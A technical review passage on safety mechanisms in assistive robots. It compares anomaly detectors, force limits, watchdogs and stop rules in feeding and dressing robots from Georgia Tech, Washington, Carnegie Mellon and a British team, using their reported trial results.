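*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (Park, Hoshi and colleagues, 2019) describes the complete Georgia Tech system. It ran on the PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms that cost $400,000 when it came out in 2010. The robot held a bowl in one hand and a spoon or fork in the other. The user controlled it with three buttons on a web page, for scooping, cleaning the spoon and feeding. When the user pressed the feed button, a camera on the robot's wrist located the mouth. The robot then shifted a prepared path to match the mouth's position, and the arm followed that path to put the tip of the spoon 4 cm inside the mouth.

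Several of the protections were simple. The motors held the arm loosely, so it gave way when it met resistance. A button cut the power to the motors, and springs kept the arms from dropping quickly when that happened. While the arm was moving, the whole touchscreen worked as a stop button. The anomaly detector ran alongside these protections. When it raised an alarm or someone touched the screen, the arm stopped and went back to where the movement had started, keeping the spoon level.

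### Learning what a normal mouthful looks like

An anomaly detector measures how unusual a situation is. It needs no examples of accidents, which would be dangerous to collect. Its weakness is that it does not measure danger, so it may flag a user's laugh but miss a spoon drifting slowly towards an eye.

Park, Erickson and colleagues (2016) presented the first version of the detector in *Multimodal execution monitoring for anomaly detection during robot manipulation*. It combined several kinds of sensor (hence "multimodal"), so it could detect an unexpected contact as well as a loud cry. It used a hidden Markov model, which treats a movement as a series of hidden stages, each with its own typical signals. If the measured signals were too improbable for the current stage, the detector raised an alarm.

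Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2018), in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-Based Variational Autoencoder*, replaced this model with a neural network. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then approximately rebuilds the input from them. A variational autoencoder produces a range of plausible values for each signal instead of a single value. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network retains information from earlier moments, so the detector can treat the same force as normal at one point in the movement and abnormal at another.

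The detector goes through the following steps 20 times a second:

1. It reads 17 numbers: the loudness of the sound (1), the force on the utensil (3), the torques in the arm's joints (7), the position of the spoon (3) and the position of the mouth (3).
2. The encoder compresses these numbers, together with its memory of the movement so far, into three numbers, *z*, which roughly represent the stage of the movement.
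3. The decoder turns *z* back into an expected value μᵢ and a spread σᵢ for each of the 17 signals.
4. The detector calculates how badly the measured signals *x*ᵢ fit those expectations.
5. It raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

The score in step 4 is the negative logarithm of the probability of the measured signals:

score = ½ Σᵢ [ (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ² + log σᵢ² + log 2π ].

Suppose the network predicts a force reading of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a spread of 0.05, and the sensor measures 0.30. The first term is then (0.20/0.05)² = 16. If the spread at that stage were 0.20, the same reading would contribute only 1. The same deviation therefore counts more at stages where normal mouthfuls vary less.

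Park and colleagues trained the network only on successful mouthfuls. Training maximised

E[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − D_KL( *q*(*z* | *x̃*) ‖ *p*ₜ(*z*) ).

The first part rewards accurate rebuilding. The second part penalises the network when its compressed description *q* differs from a reference distribution *p*ₜ, with D_KL measuring how far apart the two distributions are. The centre of *p*ₜ moves steadily from a starting value to a final value as the movement progresses, which ties *z* to the stage of the movement. The symbol *x̃* stands for the input with random noise added to discourage the network from simply copying its input to its output. Because the network was trained only on normal mouthfuls, it rebuilds data from a collision badly, and the score rises.

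A single fixed threshold would work poorly, since some stages of a normal mouthful are harder to rebuild than others. Park and colleagues therefore fitted a second model, *f̂*, that predicts the usual score at each stage. The detector raises an alarm when

score > *f̂*(*z*) + *c*.

A smaller constant *c* makes the detector more sensitive, so it catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. In this design the engineers adjust *c* themselves, although there are statistical methods for choosing such a constant so that false alarms stay below a stated rate.

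### Twelve staged anomalies

The test data came from eight able-bodied people eating yogurt, in 192 normal runs and 160 abnormal ones. The team defined 12 types of anomaly. In some, the user hit the spoon, ate aggressively, made a noise or covered their face. In others, the robot missed the mouth, collided with the face or froze. Participants watched videos showing how to cause the user anomalies, then chose the timing and force themselves. The team tested each person's runs with a detector trained on the other seven participants' runs and 1,203 extra normal runs from other people.

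Park and colleagues report an area under the curve of 0.871. This is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen abnormal run as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. At 0.871, the detector rates the normal run as more abnormal in roughly one pair out of eight. The improvement over the older method, based on a hidden Markov model, is modest. That method reached 0.812 with four hand-picked signals, and the new network reached 0.856 with the same four.

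Results from the earlier version give a better sense of how the detector performs in use. Park, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *A multimodal execution monitor with anomaly classification for robot-assisted feeding*, report that it detected anomalies with 83% accuracy among the eight able-bodied people. It was 86% accurate in the home of Henry Evans, who has been quadriplegic and unable to speak since a stroke in 2003, so it also worked with a new user in a new room. A second program, which identified the cause of each anomaly, was right only 54% of the time there, compared with 81% in the laboratory. These errors had little effect on immediate safety because the arm stopped and retreated whatever the cause. They would matter if the robot chose its response by cause, for example by calling a caregiver when the user was choking but not when the television was noisy.

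Accuracy around that level produces mostly false alarms when nearly all mouthfuls are normal. Suppose a detector catches 83% of anomalies and wrongly stops 17% of normal mouthfuls, and that 16 of 444 mouthfuls go wrong. It would catch about 13 of the 16 and interrupt about 73 of the other 428, so more than five in six alarms would be false. The test data hide this effect because nearly half of the runs were abnormal.

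### What the trials with the PR2 tested

Those counts match the longest trial of the PR2. Daehyung Park, the able-bodied first author, ate lunches and desserts from the robot on 22 days between April and July 2017, using six foods and five utensils. Park and colleagues report 16 failures in 444 executions, or 3.6%. The causes were a camera fault, false alarms from the detector, utensil collisions, a system freeze and unidentified causes. The text does not give a count for each cause, so it is unclear how many failures were false alarms. With only 16 failures in total, the detector must have run at a much less sensitive setting than in the calculation above. A less sensitive detector misses more anomalies, and the trial does not show how many it missed.

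Eight disabled people who had no part in developing the robot later ate from it at Georgia Tech. They were between 23 and 72 years old, and all had difficulty feeding themselves with ordinary utensils. The robot succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts and failed once, when a participant accidentally touched the stop button. (Each person was supposed to take 20 mouthfuls, or 160 in total, and the paper does not explain why there were fewer.) Participants gave the statement that they felt safe an average of 4.5 on a five-point scale, although one said she had felt threatened when the thick arm first approached her.

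This is a good result for the feeding system, but it barely tests the detector. Park and colleagues had turned down the detector's sensitivity for this study to avoid false alarms, reasoning that an experimenter was always there with a stop button. They had also disabled a second protection, in which the controller softened the arm's movement when its fabric skin sensed touch, so that false touch signals could not disturb the motion. Both decisions were sensible in a supervised study, but at home they would reduce the user's protection when no experimenter was there to step in.

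The detector was also trained on a narrow group of people. Those in the 2018 data were aged 19 to 35, and the team asked them to keep their upper bodies still to imitate one kind of disability. A user who has a tremor or coughs during most meals might set off alarms constantly. More training on that user's own meals would reduce the alarms, but the detector would learn to treat coughing as normal, and in someone with swallowing problems coughing can be the first sign of choking. Evans has trouble swallowing, so the team sat him upright and gave him only yogurt. The 2019 paper suggests that future robots may need a way to call a caregiver.

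### The Washington arm: what it learned and what it planned

The Washington robot is much smaller, a six-jointed arm that clamps to a wheelchair or hospital table or stands on a tripod. Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues built it with two co-authors who have quadriplegia, Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko, and describe it in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*. Schrenk helped the team list off-nominal events that could occur during a meal, such as a cough, a half-eaten bite, a wrong click or a failed network. He observed that users could handle many of these themselves if they had enough control over the robot. Schrenk died in 2023, months before a planned trial in his home, and Ko continued the work.

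At the start of a meal, the user taps a piece of food in the camera picture. Segment Anything, a large pretrained network that finds the outlines of objects, proposes three outlines, and the user picks one. A second learned component then scores seven skewering motions based on the food's appearance and selects one. The team had derived these motions from recordings of people using forks. The component can adjust its scores after every success or failure, but it is a learned policy only in a limited sense, because it selects among prepared motions and cannot create new ones. The team paused even this learning during the campus study to make the robot more reliable. The arm used one fixed motion throughout, except when a participant who wanted strawberries asked for a different one.

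Conventional software plans the rest. It searches for a path that avoids the user's body, the wheelchair and the table, and it rejects paths with large joint rotations, which might frighten the user. For longer movements, it also places an imaginary wall about 30 cm in front of the user's face. To deliver the food, the arm stops at a waiting position, detects the face and moves the fork to the mouth in a straight line. The face detector also uses machine learning, though of a small, older kind. Of the learned parts, it matters most for safety because a detection error sends the fork to the wrong place.

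### Force limits and an "all clear" signal

The Washington controllers are force-gated: they abort a movement as soon as a sensor in the fork's handle measures more than a set force. This threshold is 1 newton (N) while the arm moves toward the face, around 50 N while it skewers food, and 4 N at other times. For fork tips that touch the skin over four square millimetres, the ISO/TS 15066 pressure limit for the face corresponds to 4.4 N. The 1 N threshold is less than a quarter of that and 4 N is just under it, but 50 N is more than eleven times as high. The protection therefore depends on the software applying the right threshold at the right moment.

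The sensor also measures only forces on the fork, so it would not register the arm's elbow pressing against a shoulder. It needs time to recover its full sensitivity after the high forces of skewering, which is one reason the team could not use it to check for food on the fork. This loss of sensitivity should matter less for a 1 N limit, because a bite of food weighs perhaps a tenth of a newton.

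The second part of the safety layer is a watchdog, a small program that only checks whether the conditions for safe movement still hold. It checks sixty times a second that the force sensor and emergency stop are connected and that nobody has pressed the stop. If all three conditions hold, it sends an "all clear" message. The arm stops if no message arrives for 0.5 seconds, so it also stops if the watchdog itself crashes. Nanavati and colleagues add that keeping the safety-critical checks in one place makes the code easier to verify.

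Half a second is a long time next to a face. The arm's speed limit on the way to and from the mouth was 0.1 metres per second for the first participant and 0.12 for the others, so before the stop begins the fork can travel up to

0.1 m/s × 0.5 s = 5 cm, or 0.12 m/s × 0.5 s = 6 cm.

A fork 2 cm from the lips could end up 4 cm inside the mouth. In most cases the fork would stop sooner, because the planned path ends near the lips and the force limit works independently of the watchdog. But if the fault is a failed force sensor, the force limit fails too, and for that half second only the planned end point protects the user.

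The team could shorten the wait. To keep the travel under 2 cm at 0.12 metres per second, the arm would have to stop after about 0.17 seconds, or ten missing messages instead of thirty. This would cause more needless stops, since the force sensor sends its readings over Wi-Fi and brief gaps are common. Four of the five outside participants ranked a faster robot first among improvements, but doubling the speed with the same wait would double the distance to 12 cm.

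### Six meals on campus

In the first Washington study, five people with motor impairments and Ko each ate a meal of their choice in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. One researcher ate with them, another took notes and a third watched the software. The table gives the number of off-nominal events that the users resolved themselves and the number in which a researcher stepped in.

| User | Operated the robot by | Bites eaten | Successful pickups | Resolved by the user | Researcher stepped in |
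|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | Voice | 15 | 15 of 19 | 8 | 1 |
| Participant 2 | Stylus | 24 | 24 of 37 | 2 | 10 |
| Participant 3 | Stylus | 31 | 31 of 45 | 7 | 7 |
| Participant 4 | Touch | 30 | 30 of 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Participant 5 | Touch | 23 | 23 of 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Ko | Mouth joystick | 14 | 14 of 18 | 3 | 2 |
| All | | 137 | 137 of 182 | 47 | 24 |

The users resolved 47 of the 71 events, or about two-thirds, which supports Schrenk's idea. The share ranged from 8 of 9 for participant 1 to 2 of 12 for participant 2. (The paper's text appears to swap the percentages for these two.) Participant 4's high count comes largely from pop-up windows on his phone. In 15 of the 24 interventions, a researcher had to do something physical that the user could not have done, such as moving the plate or straightening the fork in the gripper.

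The study's feeding results are encouraging. The arm stopped where the user could eat the bite in 94% of attempts for participant 1 and in all attempts for everyone else. Most failures were missed pickups, which waste time but endanger nobody. Ko and four of the five participants agreed that they had felt confident they would stay safe. No injuries appear in the event log, but 137 bites are far too few to show that injuries are rare.

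The same log contains more revealing evidence about the safety layer. It records three presses of the emergency stop:

- During participant 3's meal, the arm began an extremely large swinging movement above the plate. A researcher pressed the button and nothing happened, so a colleague shut down the control software. The team later replaced a worn adapter.
- During Ko's meal, the arm made a similar movement. Ko pressed the button himself, and the arm stopped immediately.
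- Participant 5 pressed the button by mistake, and a researcher had to restart the software.

The first press did not register, even though the watchdog was supposed to detect a missing button. The watchdog is limited because checking that a device is connected does not establish that it works, which is why people test fire alarms by pressing the test button. Pressing the robot's button before every meal would have been an easy way to look for this fault.

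Lost connections to the force sensor caused more interruptions than dangerous events did. The log records eight, all in the meals of participants 2 and 4. The users dealt with four and the researchers with the other four. It is debatable whether these were false alarms, since the users were in no danger but the sensor had dropped out, and an arm without its force limit ought to stop. The cause was easy to identify, and in both meals researchers lifted the backpack containing the router off the floor to improve the connection.

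One stop left the robot stuck. During participant 3's meal, the fork hit the plate and the movement that should have lifted it failed. The force stayed above the limit, so the controller blocked all movement, including the one that would have relieved the pressure. A researcher lifted the arm by hand while the participant sent it back up. The team then added a recovery movement that raises the arm by 1 cm. A force limit that prevents the robot from retreating would be much more serious if the fork were at a person's mouth.

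Some of the faults involved little force, and neither the force limits nor the watchdog could have caught them. In the first meal, participant 1 sent the arm away from his mouth, but an automatic setting was still on, and the arm came straight back to his face. Every force was low and all the equipment was working, but he did not want the movement and had to send the arm away again.

### Ten meals at home

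In the second study, Ko used the robot at home for five days and fed himself ten meals, some in bed and some in his wheelchair. An occupational therapist judged that the robot had reduced his need for help at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning that a caregiver stays nearby in case he needs help. Researchers were present throughout, and one monitored the software.

The robot had more difficulty in the home than on campus. In six of the ten meals, it delivered about 80% or more of the bites to Ko's mouth on its own, and it picked up a similar share of the food in only five. Lamps, windows and white surfaces caused problems for the face detector. It once mistook reflections on Ko's forehead for a face, so a caregiver put a cap on him to prevent them. In some lighting, Ko would not let the arm approach by itself because he didn't want it "nearing my eyes".

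He bypassed the face detector and drove the arm to his mouth himself. At first this took many small commands, which he found tiring. He then changed the position in which the arm waits with the food, so that he could press one button to rotate a single joint and bring the fork straight to his mouth. Nanavati and colleagues had not anticipated this use of the settings.

Ko had replaced an unreliable learned component with his own eyes and a simple, predictable arc. This was probably safer than trusting the detector in bad light, but it made him responsible for aiming the fork. The paper does not specify whether the 1 N or the 4 N limit applied while he was driving. The workaround depended on his skill with the settings, his good eyesight and his attention. He had hoped to work while he ate but found that he had to watch the robot.

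Relying on the user has another weakness when the user controls the robot by mouth. Ko clicks his mouth joystick by sucking on a straw, which is a choking hazard while he is chewing. Participant 1, who used voice control, could not give commands with his mouth full either. Both had a separate emergency stop button within reach, but they could not use the app's gentler pause function for part of every bite.

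### What each design catches

The two teams never ran their safeguards side by side, so the comparison below is based on how each one works. It leaves out the user's stop button, which both robots had.

| Event | PR2 anomaly detector | Washington force limits and watchdog |
|---|---|---|
| The utensil presses on the face | Alarm if the force is unusual for that moment | Stop above 1 N |
| Another part of the arm hits the user | Alarm if the joint torques look unusual | The fork's sensor does not measure it |
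| The user cries out | Alarm if the sound is unusually loud | No response |
| The force sensor drops out | Not among the 12 anomalies tested | Stop after half a second |
| The camera mistakes another spot for the mouth | Alarm only if the resulting signals look unusual | No response before contact |
| The user chokes silently | Probably no response | No response |

The PR2 detector covers more kinds of event, and it can react before anyone is hurt, for example when the user shouts. Its drawback is false alarms that are hard to explain. A high score doesn't show an engineer what to repair, and the obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, as the Georgia Tech team did. The Washington layer covers fewer events, but each stop has a definite reason, and someone can fix the cause without weakening the protection. For a home without an expert in the room, that is a strong argument for using force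 limits and a watchdog as the main protection and adding a learned detector to them. The detector could then start with mild responses, such as slowing the arm or asking the user whether to continue, so that a false alarm would cause little disruption.

The Washington layer is simple, but it is not a certified safety function. It has one force sensor, one button and one wireless link, with no backup for any of them. The control software runs on a laptop. If the whole laptop froze, the program that detects a missing "all clear" would freeze too, and what the arm did next would depend on its own electronics.

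Both designs would also need changes before they could protect people from a policy cloned from demonstrations. The PR2 detector benefited from prepared paths, which made normal mouthfuls much alike. A cloned policy may reach the mouth by many routes, so normal signals would vary more and a dangerous movement would stand out less. The watchdog would work unchanged, because it checks the equipment regardless of where a command came from. The force limits would be harder to adapt. The Washington software allows 50 N when it starts a skewering motion, but a network that outputs a continuous stream of joint movements gives no signal that it has finished skewering and is now approaching the face. The designer would have to tie the limit to the fork's position instead, for example by allowing high forces only when the fork is just above the plate.

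### Newer systems: FEAST and WAFFLE

Recent feeding robots use learning in more places. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) present a system that helps with eating, drinking and wiping the mouth, and that users can adapt to their own habits. They tested it at home with two people who need help with meals, over three meals each. Like the Washington arm, it relies on users adjusting the robot, but they can ask for changes in ordinary language instead of using a settings menu. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) explains that a large language model converts a spoken or typed request into changes to the robot's behaviour tree, the structured program that determines which action comes next. Users can also define their own gestures for controlling the robot.

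This would have helped Ko, who said that the thought of adjusting the planner's model of his surroundings made his head hurt. It also makes a new kind of mistake possible. A language model asked to "be quicker" could reasonably raise the speed near the face, and the fork would then travel further before a watchdog stopped it. The language model should therefore not be able to change the force limits, the maximum speed near the face or the watchdog's waiting time. The 2026 paper also reports that an occupational therapist new to FEAST completed a set of personalisation tasks, and presents this as validation of the system's safety as well as its adaptability. One therapist's success is good evidence that a newcomer can adapt the robot, but very little evidence of how often an adaptation would hurt someone.

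*WAFFLE* (2025) describes a learned monitor for timing and comfort, which would be no substitute for a force limit. It uses wearable sensors to estimate when the user is ready for the next bite, then tells the robot to proceed or stop. Two people with motor impairments tried it on the FEAST robot, which delivered food both in front of the mouth and inside it. In the PR2 study the researchers chose the detector's sensitivity, but WAFFLE's users set the threshold themselves. They can therefore decide how assertive the robot should be, trading needless pauses against badly timed bites.

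## A dressing robot: force limits and five rules for ending a trial

The two feeding robots moved their utensils along planned paths. A group at Carnegie Mellon University has let a learned policy choose a dressing robot's movements while a volunteer's arm is in the sleeve. The university's *CMU Robot Puts on Shirts One Sleeve at a Time* cites American figures showing that 92% of nursing-home residents and people receiving care at home need help with dressing.

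A dressing robot mostly touches the person through cloth. Its gripper can be well away from the skin while the sleeve drags on a thumb or an elbow, and the fabric hides that contact from cameras. Force is therefore the most direct sign of trouble. Since 2023 the group has published three versions of its policy, which differ mainly in how they handle force.

### A policy that learned on simulated arms

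*One Policy to Dress Them All* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) covers a narrow task. The robot already holds the garment near its shoulder opening, the person holds out their right arm in a fixed pose, and the robot pulls the sleeve up to the shoulder. A depth camera supplies a point cloud, a set of points in space each labelled as garment, arm or gripper. The network turns these points into the gripper's next small shift and rotation.

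The policy was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements and adjusts itself to earn more reward. In the simulator, most of the reward came from the length of arm the sleeve covered. The upper arm counted five times as much as the forearm, to encourage turning at the elbow.

The reward also included penalties meant to keep the person safe and comfortable. The policy lost 0.01 whenever the gripper came within 1 cm of the arm. If the simulator measures distance in metres, pulling the sleeve 2 mm further along the upper arm would earn enough reward to offset this penalty. The policy also lost reward in proportion to any force above 1,000 simulator units. Such penalties discourage contact and force, but a policy may still incur them when the progress earns more reward than they take away.

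No single policy learned all the arm poses well, so Wang and colleagues trained 27 policies, each for a small range of poses, and then trained one network to imitate them all. On a dummy, this network got the sleeve past a marker near the shoulder in 50 of 50 attempts. The human study had 510 trials with 17 people, 425 with this network and 85 with a weaker policy for comparison. In the network's trials, the sleeve covered 86% of the arm on average but passed the marker only 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons the network did worse on people than on the dummy: some arms were unlike those in the simulator, and people move a little even when they try to keep still.

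Four conditions ended a trial: the sleeve covered the shoulder, the robot had taken 75 steps, it had made no progress for 15 steps, or the participant wanted to stop. None of these conditions involved force, and the policy received no force readings. If a sleeve caught on someone's elbow, the main protection was that the person could object.

### Why the simulator could not teach force

Sleeves did catch, because the policy had learned in simulation to pull too high above the arm. The simulator treats cloth as particles joined by springs, and its garments stretch more and slide more easily than real ones. A policy that pulls too high can still finish dressing the arm in simulation because the sleeve stretches, but the same pull jams a real cardigan against the arm.

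The simulator's force figures did not help either. Wang and colleagues warn that 1,000 units in the simulator are not 1,000 newtons. They chose that threshold because the simulated cloth began to pass through the simulated arm at roughly that force, so it marks where the simulation breaks down and is unrelated to pain.

Engineers can tune a simulator until its forces match measurements from a real robot. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* that this can work for a known garment on one fixed pose, but that large errors remain when the cloth deforms in ways the tuning data did not include. Dressing mostly involves such deformations. The group therefore used the simulator to teach the policy where to move and learned about force from real people.

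### Filtering out forceful movements

Sun and colleagues left the vision policy unchanged and added a second network. This network takes the point cloud *o*, the last five force readings *F* and a possible next movement *a*, and predicts the force *d* that the movement would produce. They trained it on data from 264 dressing trials with 11 people, who held their arms still.

At each step, the program samples a set of possible movements and solves a small problem:

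choose the *a* with the highest π(*a* | *o*) for which *d*(*o*, *F*, *a*) ≤ 5.4 N.

Here π(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the vision policy gives to the movement. The robot makes the movement that the policy most favours among those the second network predicts to be gentle, so the second network acts as a safety filter. Sun and colleagues took the figure of 5.4 N, about the weight of half a litre of water, from the forces in earlier successful trials and judged that it would be comfortable.

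Ten new people took part in 240 trials, a third of which used the filter. With the filter, the robot covered 81% of the arm on average, against 71% for each of two comparison policies. Limiting the force improved the dressing, probably because a movement that avoids a hard pull also tends to avoid a snag. The average excess over 5.4 N was 0.089 N with the filter, against 0.34 and 0.39 N for the comparison policies.

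That average can hide a peak, because a single reading of 9.9 N in a trial of 50 steps, with all the others under the limit, would produce the same 0.089 N. The filter also had no option to do nothing, so when every sampled movement exceeded the limit, the robot carried out the one with the lowest predicted force. This happened in about 4% of steps, or two steps in a trial of 50. Sun and colleagues therefore added a separate stop rule that ended the trial if the measured force passed 15 N.

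### Measured force as an input

Many users cannot keep an arm still for long, so Hao, Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement in *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions*. They had the simulator-trained policy dress eight people who moved their arms, recorded 192 trials, and retrained the policy on the recordings with force as an extra input.

The force reading is a vector *f* with three components. Small added networks turn it into two lists of numbers, γ and β, which adjust the features *x* that the vision network has computed at several of its layers:

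*x*′ = γ(*f*) · *x* + β(*f*).

The same picture can therefore lead to different movements depending on how hard the sleeve is pulling. If the cloth hides the elbow, a rising force may be the only sign that the elbow has bent.

Retraining needed a reward, and outside the simulator no program knew exactly how far up the arm the sleeve was. Hao and colleagues had a vision-language model compare pairs of images and pick the one in which the dressing was further along. They combined 4,000 of these comparisons with 4,000 that simply preferred the later image in a trial, and fitted a reward model to the result. To this they added a force penalty:

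penalty = 0.1 × min(1, ‖*f*‖ / 8 N)².

The penalty is 0.025 for a pull of 4 N and 0.1 for a pull of 8 N. It stops growing above 8 N, so a pull of 40 N also has a penalty of 0.1. The researchers chose 8 N because 95% of the forces in their recordings were below it. The penalty discourages everyday tugging, but it is the same for 9 N and 40 N, so protection against the rare hard pull had to come from outside the policy.

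### Five ways for a trial to end

In the 2025 human study, each trial ended as soon as one of five conditions was met. These conditions served different purposes.

| Condition | What it responds to | Protection for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has run for 80 steps | An attempt that takes too long | Limits how long the robot can pull |
| The sleeve covers the shoulder | Success | None needed |
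| No progress for more than 10 steps in a row | A stalled attempt | Indirect: it ends a snag that stays below the force limit |
| The participant asks to stop | Anything the participant notices and can report | Direct |
| The force exceeds 18 N | A strong pull on the gripper | Direct and automatic |

A laboratory needs the first three conditions so that each trial has an end and a result, but a robot that followed only these three could still hurt someone. The no-progress rule comes closest to a safeguard, because a caught sleeve usually stops advancing, but it would still let the robot tug at the sleeve for more than ten seconds.

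Of the five rules, the participant's request to stop covers the widest range of problems, including a pinched fold of skin that barely registers at the gripper. Participants said when they felt uncomfortable, and the researchers stopped the trial. The rule would give much less protection to someone who cannot speak or who has lost feeling in the arm after a stroke.

That leaves the 18 N limit, a protective stop, as the only condition that can protect a person who does not react. Eighteen newtons is roughly the weight of a 1.8 kg bag. It is also about an eighth of the 150 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows when a factory robot traps an upper arm, but the ISO limit is for a machine pressing on the body. A sleeve pulls along the arm and can twist a stiff shoulder without pressing hard anywhere. Hao and colleagues cite the 2023 filter study for the 18 N limit but do not explain why it differs from the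 15 N at which that study stopped its trials.

The robot also measured force indirectly, estimating the pull at its wrist from the torques in its joints. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates can be noisy and suggest using a dedicated force sensor. But even a perfect sensor at the wrist would measure the total pull on the garment, not where the cloth was digging in.

### A force limit and a one-second step

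Each step of the 2025 policy took about one second, mostly because a large image network had to find the garment in each new image. The paper does not say how often the robot checked the force against the 18 N limit. The check may have run continuously in the arm's controller, or only once per policy step, in which case excessive force could go undetected for about a second.

Suppose a taut sleeve adds 3 N for every centimetre that the person's arm and the gripper move apart, and the person jerks their arm away at 10 cm per second. The force then rises by 30 N per second. If the robot tests the force once per second, a reading of 17 N passes, and the pull could reach 47 N by the next test. If it tests 100 times per second, the force would be at most 0.3 N over the limit when the robot detected it, plus whatever built up while the robot was stopping.

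The figures in this example are invented. The real robot ran under impedance control, which makes an arm give way like a spring when something pulls on it. This would make the result less severe because the force would rise more slowly, but it would not limit how high the force could go.

Smoothing could add to the delay. Hao and colleagues averaged each force reading with earlier ones to reduce noise before passing it to the policy. If the stop rule used the same smoothed value, with half the weight on the new reading, a jump from 5 N to 25 N would appear as 15 N at first and as 20 N one reading later. The rule would trigger one reading late, which is harmless at 100 readings per second but adds another second of delay at one reading per second.

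Giving the policy force readings does not solve this problem, because the policy can respond only at its next step. It can ease off when a sleeve gradually tightens, but a spasm may be over before it has processed a single image of it. In a product, the force test would have to run in a fast loop independent of the camera and the network, and the maker would have to state the loop's rate and measure the delay until the arm stops.

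### What happened when the arms moved

Hao and colleagues first compared their policy with the force filter in a second simulator, which could move a simplified arm. They ran 1,680 trials per method, covering 14 arm movements, four body sizes and three garments. The policy with force as an input pulled the sleeve over 64% of the upper arm on average, compared with 37% for the filter and 36% for the original vision policy, which had no force information. The filter now did little to help get the sleeve on.

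The filter's inputs explain much of this. They include the arm's current position, recent forces and what the robot might do next, but not what the person will do next. While the arm is still, the robot's movement largely determines the next force, and the average prediction error for new participants in the 2023 study was only 0.05 N. If the person bends an elbow during the step, a robot movement that the filter approved for the earlier arm position can pull the cloth tight. In the 2025 comparison, the filter had to predict the total force over the next five steps, which gave the arm even more time to move.

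Besides relying on prediction, the filter had the handicap of choosing only among movements from a policy that had never trained with moving arms, while the new policy had retrained on 204 simulated attempts that included them. Retraining on vision alone raised the result from 0.36 to 0.44. Adding force raised it to 0.64, so the force reading appears to account for most of the improvement. These figures all measure how far the sleeve got, not how hard each method pulled, and a policy could in principle cover more of the arm by pulling harder.

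In the human study, 168 of the 264 trials used the new policy. In those trials, the garment covered an average of 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm. The 2023 policy achieved about the same coverage on still arms, though with different garments and people. Participants typically agreed that the robot had applied appropriate force and that the process was comfortable. Hao and colleagues do not report how many trials each of the five rules ended, so we cannot tell from the study how often the 18 N limit was needed or whether it ever stopped a trial too late.

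The robot covered 92% or 93% of the arm while participants waved, used a phone or reached for a bottle, but only 60% when they lowered the arm. During that movement, the garment hid nearly all of the arm from the camera, and in one failure the sleeve caught beneath the elbow. Some participants also pulled hard enough to drag the garment and the gripper down with them. This is worrying for a care robot because a tired person would lower their arm.

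The participants, aged 21 to 39, acted out the movements, copying a video for six of the seven and improvising the last. Hao and colleagues designed large movements as a stress test for events such as tremors and spasticity (involuntary muscle tightening, common after a stroke). But in the earlier sessions that produced the training data, they had asked people to move more slowly than they naturally would. A healthy person who slowly scratches their head moves the arm a long way but can stop, relax the muscles or help the sleeve along, whereas someone in a spasm may be unable to do any of these.

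### Rules that start from the hazard

In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, a British team (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) began with what could go wrong during dressing and then wrote a response to each case. They built on a hazard analysis that used two established methods, SHARD and STPA. In SHARD, analysts go through the flows of information in a system and work out what would follow if each were missing, late or wrong. In STPA, they do much the same for control actions. For example, pulling a sleeve forward is dangerous if the robot continues after the fabric has caught, so the robot is required to monitor force and pause.

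The team then had an occupational therapist pull a sleeve over the left arms of seven healthy people, who imitated four patterns of spasticity seen after strokes. A hand-held device recorded the forces in 28 trials. Rafiq and colleagues set three force bands based on what participants found comfortable. Forces up to 15 N are normal, 15 to 35 N may indicate a snag, and anything above 35 N is hazardous.

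Above 35 N, the robot follows a sequence:

1. It pauses and switches to a mode in which the arm yields to a push.
2. It asks the user through a text chatbot whether they can free the garment.
3. If they cannot, it can back up and try a slightly different path.
4. If that fails too, it gives up, returns to its starting position and notifies the user.

Under a separate rule for discomfort, the robot pauses when the user reports pain and offers to continue more slowly or to stop. If the user asks for a speed below the robot's minimum, the robot ends the attempt.

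Two healthy members of the research group tested the rules by causing snags on purpose. With the user's help, the robot resolved 25 of 31 serious snags, and the user ended the attempt in the other six. On its own, the robot resolved 20 of 23 and ran out of time on the other three. In three further trials without the rules, the force reached 40 to 60 N before the user pressed the emergency stop.

In one log, the force took 7.6 seconds to rise from 15 N to 35 N, and the robot paused about 5 milliseconds later. If the force rose steadily, it passed the 18 N limit more than six seconds before the pause. The Carnegie Mellon rule would have stopped the pulling at that point but also ended the attempt, whereas the British robot got help and carried on. At a steady rise of about 2.6 N per second, even one test per second would have detected that the limit was passed before the force reached 21 N.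 Infrequent testing is a much bigger problem for sudden jerks than for a gradual snag like this one.

During the pause, the robot's arm yielded and the user freed the cloth, so the force had fallen to 1.8 N by the time the robot resumed. A robot that only holds its position leaves the sleeve taut, with the person's arm half in it.

The pain rule is weaker because it changes the robot's speed, and in the trial that Rafiq and colleagues describe in detail, the force stayed about the same when the robot slowed down. If a tight cuff is causing the pain, slowing down only makes it last longer. The user also had to type the complaint with one arm in a sleeve, though Rafiq and colleagues plan to switch to speech.

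The dressing robot followed waypoints at the wrist, elbow and shoulder and had no learned policy. The rules use only the measured force and the user's answers, so they could supervise a learned policy just as well. The analysis also produced a planned response to each hazard, which the Carnegie Mellon list lacks. However, two colleagues who know where the snags will be are a far less demanding test than 12 outsiders moving their arms.

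### Force limits without the intended users

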